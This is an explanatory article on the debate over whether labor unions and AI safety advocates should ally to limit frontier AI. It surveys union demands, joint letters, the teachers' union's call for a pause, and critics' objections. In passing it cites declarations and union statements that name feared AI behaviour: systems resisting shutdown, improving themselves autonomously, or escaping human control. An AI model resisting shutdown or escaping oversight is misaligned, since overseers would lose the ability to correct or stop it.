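# Skeptics of an alliance between labor unions and AI safety advocates

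## The proposed alliance and the three doubts about it

AI safety advocates are people and groups whose main aim is to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Many of them want governments to restrict or slow work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time and the effort to build stronger ones. Well-known scientists support them, but very few voters do. Labor unions have millions of members, many of whom have reason to worry that AI could take their jobs. Some safety advocates have therefore proposed an alliance in which unions supply the political force that the safety cause lacks.

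Skeptics raise three doubts. Unions may want something other than limits on frontier AI. The alliance may end in narrow bargains, or in rules that protect people who already hold good positions. And it may amount to Luddism, or at least let its opponents call it that. The term comes from the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. Most of the debate and evidence comes from the United States.

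### What unions do, and for how many

A labor union is an association of workers that negotiates binding contracts on pay and working conditions with employers, a process called collective bargaining. An employer can usually replace one employee who quits over a policy. Employees who strike together are much harder to replace, so the threat of a strike wins concessions that a complaint would not. In some industries a union bargains with many competing companies at once, so no company has to fear that giving in will put it at a disadvantage to the others. Unions also lobby legislatures, endorse candidates and turn out voters.

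The Hollywood strikes of 2023 are the standard example of unions using this leverage over AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the writers' union WGA both struck over pay, streaming residuals and AI, and both mostly won, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Actors gained the right to decide whether studios make digital replicas of them and to be paid when studios do. Studios may not replace writers with generative AI or make them rewrite AI-generated scripts, work that would pay less than original writing. Writers can still use AI if the company agrees.

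Few American workers have a union contract. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026) counts 14.7 million union members in 2025, or 10.0% of wage and salary workers, down from 20.1% in 1983. Including nonmembers who work under a union contract raises the 2025 share to 11.2%. Membership is much higher in the public sector (32.9%) than in the private sector (5.9%). Teachers and librarians are among the most unionized workers in the country. In professional and technical services, an industry group that includes law firms, consultancies and much of the software business, the membership rate is 1.3%.

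Unions have bargaining power mostly in workplaces that don't build AI. A strike by teachers or nurses can change how a school district or hospital uses a chatbot, but it can't stop an AI company from training the next one. If labor is to restrain frontier AI, it will have to do so mainly through legislation, which union members can influence as voters.

### Rules for using AI and rules for building it

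Developing an AI system means building and training it, and deploying it means putting it to use. An organization can do one without the other. A company can train a powerful system and keep it in-house for months, and a hospital can deploy a system it had no part in making.

Workplace rules govern the deployment of AI by employers, for instance through notice, consent, human review, pay, or bans on replacing staff. The Hollywood contracts are an example. Frontier limits restrict or slow the development of the most capable systems. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would set such limits. According to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), the bill would permanently ban the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), pause advanced AI research until the US has a strict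 new safety regime, and direct the government to seek international treaties.

When unions and safety advocates both say they want AI regulation, they could be asking for laws that don't overlap, though a listener may conclude that they agree. A studio could honor every clause of the writers' contract while an AI company trained a system a hundred times larger than today's. A ban on superintelligence would not help a call-center worker whose employer replaces her with an existing chatbot.

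### The case for the alliance

The case for the alliance starts from the safety movement's weakness on its own. In March 2026, Understanding AI reported, 200 people marched on Anthropic's San Francisco office in a protest called Stop the AI Race, the largest AI safety protest in US history. Earlier ones had drawn closer to 25. On the other side, Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

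For years safety advocates mostly avoided this contest of numbers and tried to persuade officials and executives directly. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the safety community argues about strategy, takes California's SB 1047 as proof that this quiet approach failed. The bill covered only very large or costly models and would have required safety protocols, yearly outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. The leading AI companies fought it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The post argues that if a bill that mild cannot become law, moderation achieves nothing, and advocates should go to town halls, churches and unions to make stronger measures possible.

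Alex McCoy, who heads left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, makes the political case for the alliance. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organized constituencies that show up will shape the result. If safety advocates stay away from politics, he said, their concerns "will be left out." He doesn't think better persuasion can fix this, because the industry will always have more money and influence than a persuasive cause "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together." McCoy also thinks unions and safety advocates share an opponent. He calls job loss, surveillance and data centers symptoms, and says the disease is a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody.

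Polling supports McCoy's worry. In a 2025 survey that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. A concern ranked that low will not get into a bill on its own. The low ranking also explains why some people fear that allies would drop it.

Even Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment and the most persistent critic of popular safety politics, agrees with much of this. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (2025), he wrote that slowdowns of AI development and large international bodies require a lot of political capital, and that experts are unlikely to achieve them through backroom agreements.

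Some union leaders already talk about AI in terms that safety advocates would recognize. In April 2026, the heads of the autoworkers' union, the teachers' union and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, joined Sanders at a press conference. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous." She was objecting to how AI is being developed. Union bodies and safety groups have also both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

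AI safety groups are courting unions. The Future of Life Institute's staff profile *Wes McEnany* lists him as Labor Outreach and Coalition Builder. He spent over a decade organizing health care workers and launched the campaign that helped establish a union at Google. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* reports that a young AI safety coalition in Pittsburgh includes two unions, each with about 1,000 members. Those unions are very small, but each has about five times as many members as the record-setting protest had participants.

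The case for the alliance requires only a law that a union electrician or nurse and a safety advocate would both support, even if their reasons differ. The union member does not have to believe that AI could kill everyone.

### Sterri and Skjelbred's argument

*Automation and its Discontents*, a 2025 paper by the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, gives the fullest account of how this could work. They assume that humanity may need a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research, and ask what could create the political will for one. Three other philosophers, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, had suggested letting AI accidents happen and using the alarm to win a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred find this ethically doubtful. They also think it may not work, because companies can pass off a small accident as a fixable glitch, a huge one may come too late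 to matter, and the most dangerous systems may give no warning. They think mass job loss is more likely to happen and harder to explain away.

Their argument begins with the speed of automation. When AI replaces workers rapidly, the labor market cannot absorb them in time, because finding a job takes months and retraining takes longer. Some people will not retrain at all because they expect AI to take the new job before they are ready for it, which the paper calls "anticipatory helplessness." Sudden unemployment on this scale produces anger and radicalization.

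Unions and economic justice groups then turn the anger into demands. Sterri and Skjelbred expect others to join them, including employers' organizations and small businesses facing ruin from rapid automation. They also expect labor to coordinate across borders better than safety organizations, which consist of a small elite. Workers in countries that automation has not yet reached could mobilize because they see it coming. In their scenario, this pressure leads governments to sign and enforce a global ban on frontier AI research. The public supports freezing AI at a level where it cannot damage employment further, "thereby incidentally protecting against the existential risk."

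The word "incidentally" matters a great deal here because the workers want to keep their jobs, and a research ban is one way to do that. A ban on replacing staff or a generous severance law would be another, and neither would affect frontier research.

The paper acknowledges that its main condition is for automation to arrive as a fast shock from outside. If displacement is gradual, it says, new sectors have time to take workers in, and elites can manage dissent with a series of small concessions. Workers also stop seeing themselves as victims of a common crisis, and each may conclude that he personally failed to learn the right skills.

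Sterri and Skjelbred openly acknowledge an uncomfortable implication of this. If the plan needs a shock, its supporters might in the short run favor faster automation and oppose policies that soften the blow. Their examples of such policies are labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and income support, which are roughly what unions fight for. They recognize that it would be hard to lead a workers' uprising against automation after doing nothing to prevent it. So they imagine a split within the safety community, with some people hastening the backlash and others building the coalition that will use it. They leave open whether the two groups could coordinate without the plan becoming public, which would defeat it. Publishing the idea in a journal presumably makes it harder to keep the plan secret.

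The argument is coherent, but its conclusion depends on several conditions being met. The paper's historical precedent, the Luddites, supports the step from displacement to anger. But the paper gives no example of labor movements winning an international ban on a line of research, which is the step that matters most to safety advocates. It is also unclear whether the shock is coming in the form the argument requires. The paper itself describes business adoption of AI as quite slow so far. Mills Rodrigo (2026) notes in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that by December 2026 employers had cited AI in the layoffs of tens of thousands of American workers. That is a small number in a workforce of nearly 150 million employees, though it could grow quickly.

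### Who holds the doubts

The oldest doubt is that unions want something other than AI safety. Unions answer to their members, who mostly want pay, security and a say in how employers use new tools, all of which workplace rules can provide. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this doubt around 2023. One, replying to *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, compared unions of AI company staff to those of police officers and longshoremen, whose interests can diverge sharply from society's, and expected them to want their employers to "aggressively commercialize." Another had talked with employees at the major labs and thought they were less worried about safety than their managers. A commenter on a similar post, *Unions for AI safety?*, said the main crux was whether workers are more cautious than their bosses. People in both threads disagreed with the skeptics.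 One replied that owners collect most of the gains from a reckless launch, while staff without stock options share the danger and may also lose their jobs. These comments were about unions inside AI companies, so they bear only loosely on unions of teachers or truck drivers.

Critics on the labor side share this doubt because they distrust the safety movement. Some on the left regard talk of extinction as "criti-hype," criticism that flatters the industry by exaggerating what its products can do, according to Jacobin, which disagrees with them. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about labor and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left."

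In *Let's Not Confuse Labor's Problems with White-Collar AI Doomerism*, the labor writer Benjamin Fong (2026) agrees that unions face a crisis but denies that AI is its source. If AI eliminated 30% of professional jobs over the next decade, he says, unions would lose 1.65 million members. A loss that size today would lower the membership rate from 10% to 8.9%, which he calls bad but survivable. Sterri and Skjelbred would focus on the more than 11 million jobs lost in the same scenario. Spread over ten years, however, those losses look a lot like the gradual displacement that they say defuses a revolt.

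The second doubt, about narrow bargains and protection for incumbents (workers, professions or firms whose position AI threatens), is mainly Leicht's. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argues that a popular movement that draws on incumbents' fears would drift from its purpose until more attractive causes took it over. He also thinks it is a mistake to count on job losses to produce support for strong AI regulation because politicians have other ways to respond to them, as he writes in *AI & Jobs*.

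Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and think that slowing it does harm, make the charge of Luddism in earnest. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that impeding AI "is a form of murder," as quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. The AI researcher Andrew Ng is milder. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but accuses an "anti-AI coalition" of looking for whatever argument will slow progress. An alliance with unions closely fits that description, so the charge also worries people who reject it. Leicht warned that siding with threatened workers would make it much harder to present safety policy to Republican technology officials as pro-technology.

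These skeptics have different goals, so it would be a mistake to add their objections together. Leicht and the Forum commenters want good policy on catastrophic risk and fear that unions would not deliver it. Andreessen fears that a coalition against AI might succeed. Many of the labor-side critics want action on surveillance, working conditions and jobs now. If the alliance produced strong workplace rules but no limits on frontier AI, those critics could reasonably call it a victory, while the Forum commenters would say it had failed in the way they expected.

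## Whether unions want limits on frontier AI

Skeptics of the alliance claim that unions want AI policy to provide job protection, payment when AI uses their members' work, and a right to consent before employers install it, rather than limits on frontier AI. Union leaders could have these priorities without being cynical or ignorant. Members elect them, and a warehouse worker whose schedule comes from an algorithm already has a grievance. A union that put superintelligence ahead of her complaint would arguably be neglecting its job.

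Most of the written demands that unions have signed support the skeptics, who doubt that unions want limits on frontier AI. The best evidence against the skeptics is recent and comes mainly from the teachers' union.

### What the AFL-CIO asks for

The broadest list of what American unions want is the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of eight principles from October 2025.

| Principle | Main demands | What it would govern |
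|---|---|---|
| 1. Labor rights and bargaining | Negotiation over new technology, advance notice of job cuts, income support | Deployment by employers |
| 2. Guardrails at work | Consent to data collection, human review and appeal of automated decisions, testing before and during use, whistleblower protection | Deployment by employers |
| 3. Copyright | Consent and pay before companies train AI on creative work | Training data, and so part of development |
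| 4. Workforce training | Apprenticeships and union-run courses | Help for workers |
| 5. Worker voice in research | A role for unions in publicly funded AI research | Development with public money |
| 6. Transparency and accountability | Explanations, a right to override AI, liability for systems that harm workers or the public | Deployment, and the liability of developers |
| 7. Government procurement | No public money for unsafe systems, early talks with unions | Deployment by public agencies |
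| 8. Civil rights and democracy | Bars on discriminatory systems, penalties for undermining elections | Particular uses of AI |

None of the eight principles would restrict how capable an AI system may become. The copyright principle could make training more expensive, since frontier models learn from huge amounts of human work, but a company that paid for that work could train any model it wanted. The research principle applies to taxpayer-funded projects, but private companies fund most frontier work.

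Liability comes closest to what safety advocates want. The prospect of heavy penalties for harming the public gives developers a reason to be careful, which is partly why the AFL-CIO says it wants them. But courts impose liability after the harm. The catastrophes safety advocates worry about could cause far more damage than the company responsible could pay for, or kill everyone who could sue it.

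In June 2026 the federation turned the principles into a campaign with *Resolution 7*, which used broader language. The 2025 text referred to Americans shaping "how, when and if new technology is deployed." The resolution puts working people in charge of "how and whether AI and other advanced technologies are developed and deployed." Read literally, that includes deciding not to build superintelligence, so a safety advocate could fairly quote it to union members.

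However, the AFL-CIO proposes no way for anyone to decide the "whether." Its campaign has three objectives. The first is state legislation against discrimination, privacy violations and dangers to health and safety, along with limits on AI in government. The second is to prevent job loss and build a stronger safety net. The third would require employers to bargain over the "development and deployment of AI and technology in the workplace" and give workers a share of the economic gains. Because the third objective is limited to AI "in the workplace," it covers the companies that train frontier models only as employers of their own staff.

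The AFL-CIO also fears a different danger than safety advocates do. It describes AI as resting on technologies that are "often fundamentally flawed," sold with false promises and then used to spy on workers or replace them. Safety advocates mostly fear AI that works extremely well. The two fears can lead to the same demand, such as testing systems before release, and the federation does resolve to stop the industry from unleashing "untested and potentially dangerous technologies." But they lead to different demands about systems that no employer has bought yet.

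### Two letters to Congress

Unions and AI safety groups have signed a joint letter to Congress. The Economic Policy Institute organized it in May 2026 with two other groups and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the federation's technology policy arm, according to the think tank's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The signers included the AFL-CIO and unions of teachers, service workers, public employees, communications workers, grocery workers and screenwriters. They also included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, three groups that campaign for limits on frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute signed after the organizers had delivered the letter.

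The signatories warned about discrimination, surveillance and threats to the economic stability of working families, and they urged Congress to put workers at the center of any federal AI law. They did not ask for a pause, a ban on superintelligence or mandatory tests of frontier models, so the safety groups that signed were supporting labor's agenda in this case.

Four months later the same three safety groups made a request closer to their own priorities. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published on September 16, they called for mandatory federal safety standards for advanced AI and independent audits of the most advanced models. According to the letter, such systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." The twenty signers included groups from outside AI safety, such as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute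 for Family Studies, but no unions.

The lack of union signatures is weak evidence, since the organizers may not have asked any unions or may have been in a hurry. Still, support so far looks one-sided, because safety groups publicly backed workplace rules and unions did not do the same for frontier standards.

The one demand the letters share is that federal law set a minimum that states can exceed, rather than preempt, or override, state laws. This overlap is useful to safety advocates because a broad preemption law could override California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, which impose safety and reporting duties on frontier developers. Unions that defend a state's right to regulate workplace surveillance are also defending its right to regulate frontier AI, whether or not they care about frontier AI.

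### The split over data centers

Some union members would lose work if frontier development slowed. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centers, which electricians, plumbers and welders help build. Hsu and Martin (2026) reported for NPR in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that the building trades unions were already benefiting from the boom, while other unions concentrated on protections for workers. Construction workers move from project to project, so their unions have a strong interest in whether the next one goes ahead. In 2026 building trades unions signed agreements with OpenAI, and they have opposed moratoriums on data centers.

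The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) takes a very different position. Its July 2026 resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demands enforceable limits on the carbon emissions, water and energy use of data centers, and a "tech tax" that would cover their operations. The union cites climate and pollution, and also complains that AI expansion could divert public money from schools to private infrastructure. Teachers may therefore see a threat to the education budget in a construction project that gives electricians three years of work.

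The AFL-CIO has to keep both kinds of union inside one federation. In *Resolution 7*, which also criticizes reckless billionaires, it calls the growth of the power sector "a tremendous opportunity to organize" and asks for faster permits for energy projects. Data centers are one of the main reasons demand for electricity is growing. If the federation endorsed a pause on frontier AI, it would be asking some of its affiliates to give up work because of a danger their members may not believe in.

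A union can oppose a data center moratorium and still support some limits on frontier AI. Data centers also run existing models, so a ban on superintelligence would leave plenty to build, and mandatory safety tests would leave even more. But investors are paying for much of the current construction because they expect far more powerful AI, so the building trades have good reason to worry that limits could reduce their work.

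Some unions are also divided internally. In *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, Arria (2026) found that some leaders who embrace AI face pushback from their own members. Safety advocates who talk about winning over "labor" should probably say which unions they mean, and whether they mean the leaders or the members.

### Unions that have backed frontier limits

In September 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to Governor Newsom urging him to sign SB 1047. The bill contained nothing about digital replicas, residuals or casting, so the union's support is hard to explain if unions care only about their members' jobs and pay. That same month Newsom signed two bills on digital replicas that the union had championed, then vetoed SB 1047. Writing a letter of support takes far less effort than campaigning for one's own bill, but the union did take a side while Newsom was still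 deciding.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 goes much further than SB 1047. It says development of superintelligence "should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" that developers could keep it safe and under control, and until there is strong public support for building it. It also rules out systems that can improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Three national labor bodies are on its public list of endorsers: the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA. The AFL-CIO itself is not listed, so reports that it endorsed a ban on superintelligence would be wrong, though its technology arm did endorse a document containing one.

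Those three bodies may not support everything in the declaration. It has 33 principles, on subjects from child protection to monopolies, and in the text that the Future of Life Institute published, the signatories agree with "the spirit" of them. An actors' union could sign because it wants AI-generated content labeled and consider the rest harmless. The press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), gives AI personhood, labeling and criminal liability for executives as examples, but not superintelligence.

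On the other hand, he describes several in-person drafting workshops and a final gathering in New Orleans to ratify the text, so the superintelligence clause was no secret. Endorsers could also register doubts. The Project Liberty Institute attached a note saying that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work, but none of the three labor bodies attached one.

The Tech Institute's policy work has a different emphasis. It has been working with the Economic Policy Institute and two other groups on a series about federal AI policy for workers. The first installment covered unemployment insurance, and the second was *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*.

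### The teachers' union

The AFT, which has 1.8 million members, has moved further toward the safety movement than the other unions discussed here. In summer 2025 it wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies making AI for schools, as Sparks (2026) reported in Education Week. By May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, was calling for restrictions on AI tools aimed at students.

The July resolution made that position official. It also calls for bargaining rights over every stage of AI adoption, a right to refuse unsafe or untested systems, no student-facing AI in elementary schools, no companion chatbots for children under 16, and democratic oversight of how companies develop AI. Although the AFT had endorsed the declaration only four months earlier, its own lengthy program contains no pause on frontier development and no clause on superintelligence. The omission of the demand that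 safety advocates care about most is probably the skeptics' best single piece of evidence.

Weingarten then went well beyond the resolution. On September 15 she spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, and five days later she published *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), a column urging officials to make safety as important as innovation. She said warnings that rogue AI agents could dominate or extinguish humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction," according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*.

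On December 1, Weingarten (2026) called in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* for "an immediate pause on the development and deployment of frontier AI systems" that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival, until enforceable and independently verified safeguards exist. She also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities. These are limits on frontier AI, and they are stricter than anything in SB 1047. Other unions may not share her position, but skeptics can no longer say that no major American labor leader wants to stop frontier development.

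It is less clear that Weingarten's union wants a pause. She wrote in the first person, and the delegates who passed the July resolution had not voted for one. Her post also covers student privacy, professional judgment and the danger of an AI investment bubble. She calls the bubble's opaque financing an "existential threat" to members' retirement security, which members may find easier to picture than an existential threat to humanity.

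The day after her post appeared, CalMatters published *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026), an essay calling for a moratorium on AI in schools until teachers get training and the state adopts stronger privacy rules. The moratorium would limit deployment in schools but would not restrict AI development.

### The academy and its funders

Weingarten's union also works with the companies she wants to pause. The AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, launched a national AI academy for educators with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Boyer, *AFT AI Symposium charts creative, ethical path forward*). The union announced the academy in July 2025 as a $23 million project funded by the three companies.

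Some members objected early. In *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten*, DeAngelis (2025) and another New York chapter leader wrote that the union had launched the academy with little input from the rank and file. DeAngelis handed Weingarten the letter and a copy of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's critical book about OpenAI.

The partnership has since produced rules as well as training. On September 8, 2026, the AFT (2026) announced, with Microsoft, a "National AI Safety & Privacy Standard" for schools, which the union describes as legally enforceable. *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), from the far-left World Socialist Web Site, gives the most hostile reading and points out that the union negotiated the standard with a company that funds its academy.

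The money from OpenAI and Anthropic is a fair reason for suspicion, but it is poor evidence that the companies control what Weingarten says about frontier AI. She wants to pause the systems they are building, so if their funding was meant to keep her quiet, it failed. She says that using AI to help a teacher teach differs profoundly from building autonomous systems that may escape human control, and that she will work with companies that accept binding safeguards. That position is consistent, though a cynic could answer that her call for a pause does the funders no harm as long as Congress ignores it, and that she would only really be tested if a pause had the votes to pass.

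### Doubts from the labor side and inside the labs

Some people ask whether unions should want the safety movement as an ally. Brian Chen, of the research institute Data & Society, has argued that the "AI safety" banner serves labor and justice groups badly. The AFL-CIO's principles suggest one way this could happen. In them, safety mostly means that software doesn't push people to work at a pace that injures them, or overrule a nurse who can see that it is wrong. A legislature could pass a law on catastrophic risk that binds a handful of companies and announce that it had dealt with AI safety, without changing conditions in any warehouse. Labor's numbers would then have helped the safety movement get its law, which is the reverse of what the skeptics fear.

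Chen's objection is a stronger argument against uniting under the label "safety" than against cooperating. Data & Society signed the May letter to Congress alongside the Future of Life Institute. The letter was about workers, and the organizations could sign it without agreeing on what "safety" means.

The unions discussed so far mostly represent people who use AI or compete with it. Employees of the AI companies, by contrast, could interrupt frontier development directly if enough of them walked out. Whether they would do so for safety depends on whether they are more cautious than their managers, and some commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that they are. The Communications Workers of America, whose affiliates include a union of Google workers, signed the May letter. But it represents far more people in telecommunications than in AI, so its signature is weak evidence of what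 the staff of a frontier lab would vote for.

### Agreement or priority

Skeptics and supporters of the alliance can accept nearly all of these facts and still disagree about how much a union's signature shows about its priorities. A union gives up almost nothing by endorsing 33 principles. In the declaration's own polling from March 2026, 69% of likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, yet existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in the 2025 survey that Transformer cited. Like these voters, unions may readily agree when asked but be unlikely to raise the subject themselves.

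Unions behave differently when they want something badly. Around Labor Day 2026, they were publicly pressing California Governor Newsom to sign bills on AI protections for workers, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026).

By that standard, the declaration is the weakest evidence for the alliance. SAG-AFTRA's letter on SB 1047 is stronger evidence because the union took a position on a bill that powerful companies were fighting. Weingarten's call for a pause asks for the most, but it is new and so far reflects her position more than her union's.

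Support that takes little effort still has some value. If a frontier bill reaches a vote, a senator may care that the teachers' union supports it, even if the union's lobbyists spent little time on it. Getting the bill to a vote takes more effort. The AFT could show that it will do more by asking its convention delegates to vote on a pause, by sending its lobbyists to work for the bill that Sanders and Casar have announced, or by withholding an endorsement from a candidate who is good on school funding but bad on frontier AI.

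## Whether the alliance would end in narrow bargains or protection for incumbents

A union can sincerely support a pause on frontier AI and still settle for much less. Employers can offer its members money and job guarantees now, while a pause depends on Congress and would pay them nothing. Skeptics fear that unions would accept the employers' offer, and that safety advocates would have spent their effort helping unions get better terms.

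### How a payment can settle the dispute

Suppose an insurance company employs 1,000 claims handlers at $60,000 a year each. An AI system that costs $15 million a year can do all their work, so replacing them would save the company $45 million a year. The handlers would find other jobs, but at $40,000, so together they would lose $20 million a year. Any yearly payment from the company to the handlers between $20 million and $45 million would leave both sides better off than if the company had never bought the system. If they agree on $30 million, the handlers gain $10 million a year, the company gains $15 million, and the dispute ends.

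Now suppose the AI developer spends its new revenue on training a stronger model, which slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe, at an expected cost to the American public of $50 million a year. Overall, the deal leaves the country $25 million a year worse off, but neither side has a reason to bring this up. Spread over about 340 million people, the cost comes to 15 cents each, so the 1,000 handlers together bear about $150 of it. They would regret the deal only if the cost to the public passed $3.4 trillion a year.

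The $50 million is arbitrary, and nobody knows how to estimate the real figure. This can happen even if the handlers are neither greedy nor badly informed, because their union represents them, the company's lawyers represent the company, and nobody in the negotiation represents the public.

West Coast dockworkers made a bargain of this kind in 1960. Their union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), let employers bring in labor-saving machinery much more freely. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The deal was good for men who already had secure jobs on the docks but gave nothing to people who might have become dockworkers later.

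A payment can't settle the dispute if AI also threatens the jobs the handlers would move to. With no other work available, they would lose their full $60 million in wages, which is more than the company gains. Sterri and Skjelbred rely on roughly this situation. Even then, a rule against replacing the handlers would satisfy them.

### Crowding out and drift

Leicht argued in 2025 that job losses could draw political attention away from other AI problems. People notice when they or their friends lose work, and they vote on it. Politicians in both parties are also used to promising jobs. He saw an early sign at the White House launch of Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, where reporters kept asking about unemployment while executives promised to transform science.

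He expected politicians to turn to existing policy ideas, such as job guarantees, oversight requirements that slow adoption, or bans on automating particular tasks. He also thought they might withdraw easy permits and support for new power plants, which would affect frontier development. Job politics could therefore help safety advocates unintentionally. It also hasn't completely crowded them out, since the bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence.

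Leicht's argument about drift is separate, and I think harder to answer.

A popular movement needs fixed demands, because its members measure success by them and treat a change of goal as a betrayal. But useful safety policy changes with the technology. Leicht writes that a movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, whereas nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling.

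Leicht expects such a movement to fill with causes that can win visible victories. He calls the result capture, meaning that other interests turn the movement to their own ends. Politicians would make this worse, because they could respond to "people want AI regulation" with a law that may do nothing for safety. A union partner makes this easier, because they can pass a workplace law, have the union praise it, and tell voters that they have dealt with AI.

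Leicht wrote in 2025 that the safety movement had no overarching goal as ambitious as Britain's exit from the European Union, which had united a very mixed crowd. That part of the argument is now outdated, because a ban on superintelligence is such a goal, and it doesn't depend on a technical threshold that goes out of date. The lack of a visible measure of success remains a problem.

Leicht still sees a role for labor, but he prefers several narrow organizations that each speak for one group about its own concern, such as labor on work or artists on copyright. His model is Encode, which paired youth advocacy with laws against child sexual abuse material. He thinks narrow groups are harder to capture and can still lend their political influence from one fight to the next. But a group that exists to protect artists' copyright will mostly win copyright rules, so someone else would still have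 to get limits on frontier AI passed.

Leicht is also skeptical of barriers to adoption, such as laws that reserve certain tasks for humans. In his essay on AI and jobs, he grants that they would slow automation for a while, but expects firms to find workarounds and restricted economies to fall behind their competitors. A separate objection, based on catastrophic risk rather than economics, is that a dangerous system may do its damage before any ordinary employer has bought it. Leicht comes close to this objection when he warns that confining advanced models to internal use in the labs can look like a victory but be counterproductive.

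### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a less innocent kind of alliance. Baptists support laws that close liquor stores on Sundays because they want less drinking, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they want a day without legal competition. The Baptists give politicians a moral argument to use in public for laws that also bring the bootleggers profit.

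Organized labor has backed a public-interest regulation to protect jobs before. In the 1970s, burning low-sulfur western coal was often the cheapest way for American power plants to pollute less, but it threatened jobs in eastern mines, where the coal contains more sulfur. The United Mine Workers and eastern coal producers backed 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act that pushed new plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, whichever coal they burned. Environmentalists got a real pollution rule, but Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that the country paid far too much for it.

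Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could cause a disaster, and the bootleggers are the heads of AI companies, who would profit if regulation kept out startups and open-source rivals. He thinks the bootleggers tend to win. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, so he also has a financial interest in the rules.

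His version doesn't fit unions very well. He worries about AI companies that want to keep competitors out of frontier development, but the incumbents in a labor alliance are workers who want to keep their jobs. A teachers' union gains nothing from a licensing system that favors OpenAI over a startup. The miners are a closer parallel.

Selfish supporters don't make a rule bad. An actor who backs an AI pause because it delays her replacement is backing the same pause that a safety advocate wants. The alliance would have a problem if, during drafting, legislators offered to replace the pause with a staffing clause and the actor's union accepted.

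### What workers have won

The contracts and sector rules that unions have sought give some idea of what they would accept.

| Rule | Main terms | Who it protects | What AI developers can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild contract, 2023 | Studios may not use AI text to cut a writer's credit or pay, or require writers to use AI | Screenwriters | Train stronger models; the guild only reserved the right to challenge training on scripts |
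| SAG-AFTRA contract, 2023 | Consent and pay for digital replicas | Performers | Train any model, including video models |
| East and Gulf Coast dock contract, ratified 2025 | No fully automated terminals or equipment; agreed staffing for partly automated equipment | Dockworkers | Train any model |
| Massachusetts bill on driverless vehicles | A human operator on board | Drivers, and possibly other road users | Develop any system, including better driving software |
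| Oregon law on the title "nurse," 2025 | Only humans may use the title | Nurses, and patients whom a chatbot might mislead | Build medical AI and sell it under another name |

None of these rules limits frontier development, and some serve the public much more than others. Oregon's law costs almost nothing and stops a plausible deception. The Massachusetts bill has the support of people who worry about crashes and of the Teamsters, whose members drive for a living. Its requirement to pay a person to sit in every driverless truck would remove much of the reason to buy one. The dock contract also raises wages by about 62% over six years, and shippers and their customers pay for any efficiency the ports give up.

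Journalists have bargained for similar terms. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes NewsGuild contracts that protect union members' work and require human oversight of AI-assisted journalism.

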